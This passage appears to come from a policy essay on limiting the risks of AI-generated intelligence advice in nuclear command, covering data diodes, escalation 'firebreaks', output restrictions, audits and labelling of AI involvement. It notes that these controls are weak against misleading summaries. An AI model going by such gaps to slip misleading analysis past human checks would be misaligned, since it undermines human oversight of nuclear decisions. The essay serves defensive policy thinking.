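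Proposals described by Pravda.Ru would physically separate launch systems from networks that run analytical AI. Data would pass through one-way connections called data diodes, with a human operator at each, and a launch would require two mechanical keys. A data diode can stop an intruder from sending commands backward through the link, but it would still let a false intelligence summary through because it controls only the direction of data, not its accuracy.

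*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead toward nuclear escalation. A firebreak can recognize an order to open a missile silo because the order has a fixed form, but it would be much harder to detect a paragraph that makes an ordinary exercise sound sinister. For advice, a simpler version would limit what the software may produce. The software could report that an object is a missile and where it is heading, but its output would have no field for the enemy's intentions or a recommended response.

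Audit trails would do little for a president who has ten minutes to decide and can't read a log of how a summary was produced. They would be more useful after drills and false alarms, when investigators could use them to check whether two agencies had relied on the same model. The Arms Control Association also wants regular reporting and independent audits. Those could work inside one country if the auditors had the necessary clearances and didn't answer to the command they were checking. A rival government would have to take the published results on trust.

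Better wording of commitments to human control would also help. Lin prefers "meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment" to a bare promise of human control, because those phrases direct attention to what the person is supposed to do. But they are still vague enough for any government to claim it complies. A rule specific enough for an officer to clearly violate would be more useful. For example, a command could require every judgment of an enemy's intentions that reaches the president to include a label showing any AI involvement and at least one piece of supporting evidence that no AI had processed. An auditor could then check fifty old briefings and count the violations.

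Some agreements could make AI advice less dangerous without regulating AI. Before the Shenzhen summit, Heather Williams, a nuclear specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said advance notice of missile launches was one of the easiest things the three countries could agree on. China had drawn criticism in July for testing a submarine-launched missile without the standard notice. Advance notice would give officers on watch a reason to doubt an alarm, and that reason would not depend on the software they were using. The notice could be false, so they would still have to watch the radar. But each country could use its own satellites to check how reliably the others had announced their launches.
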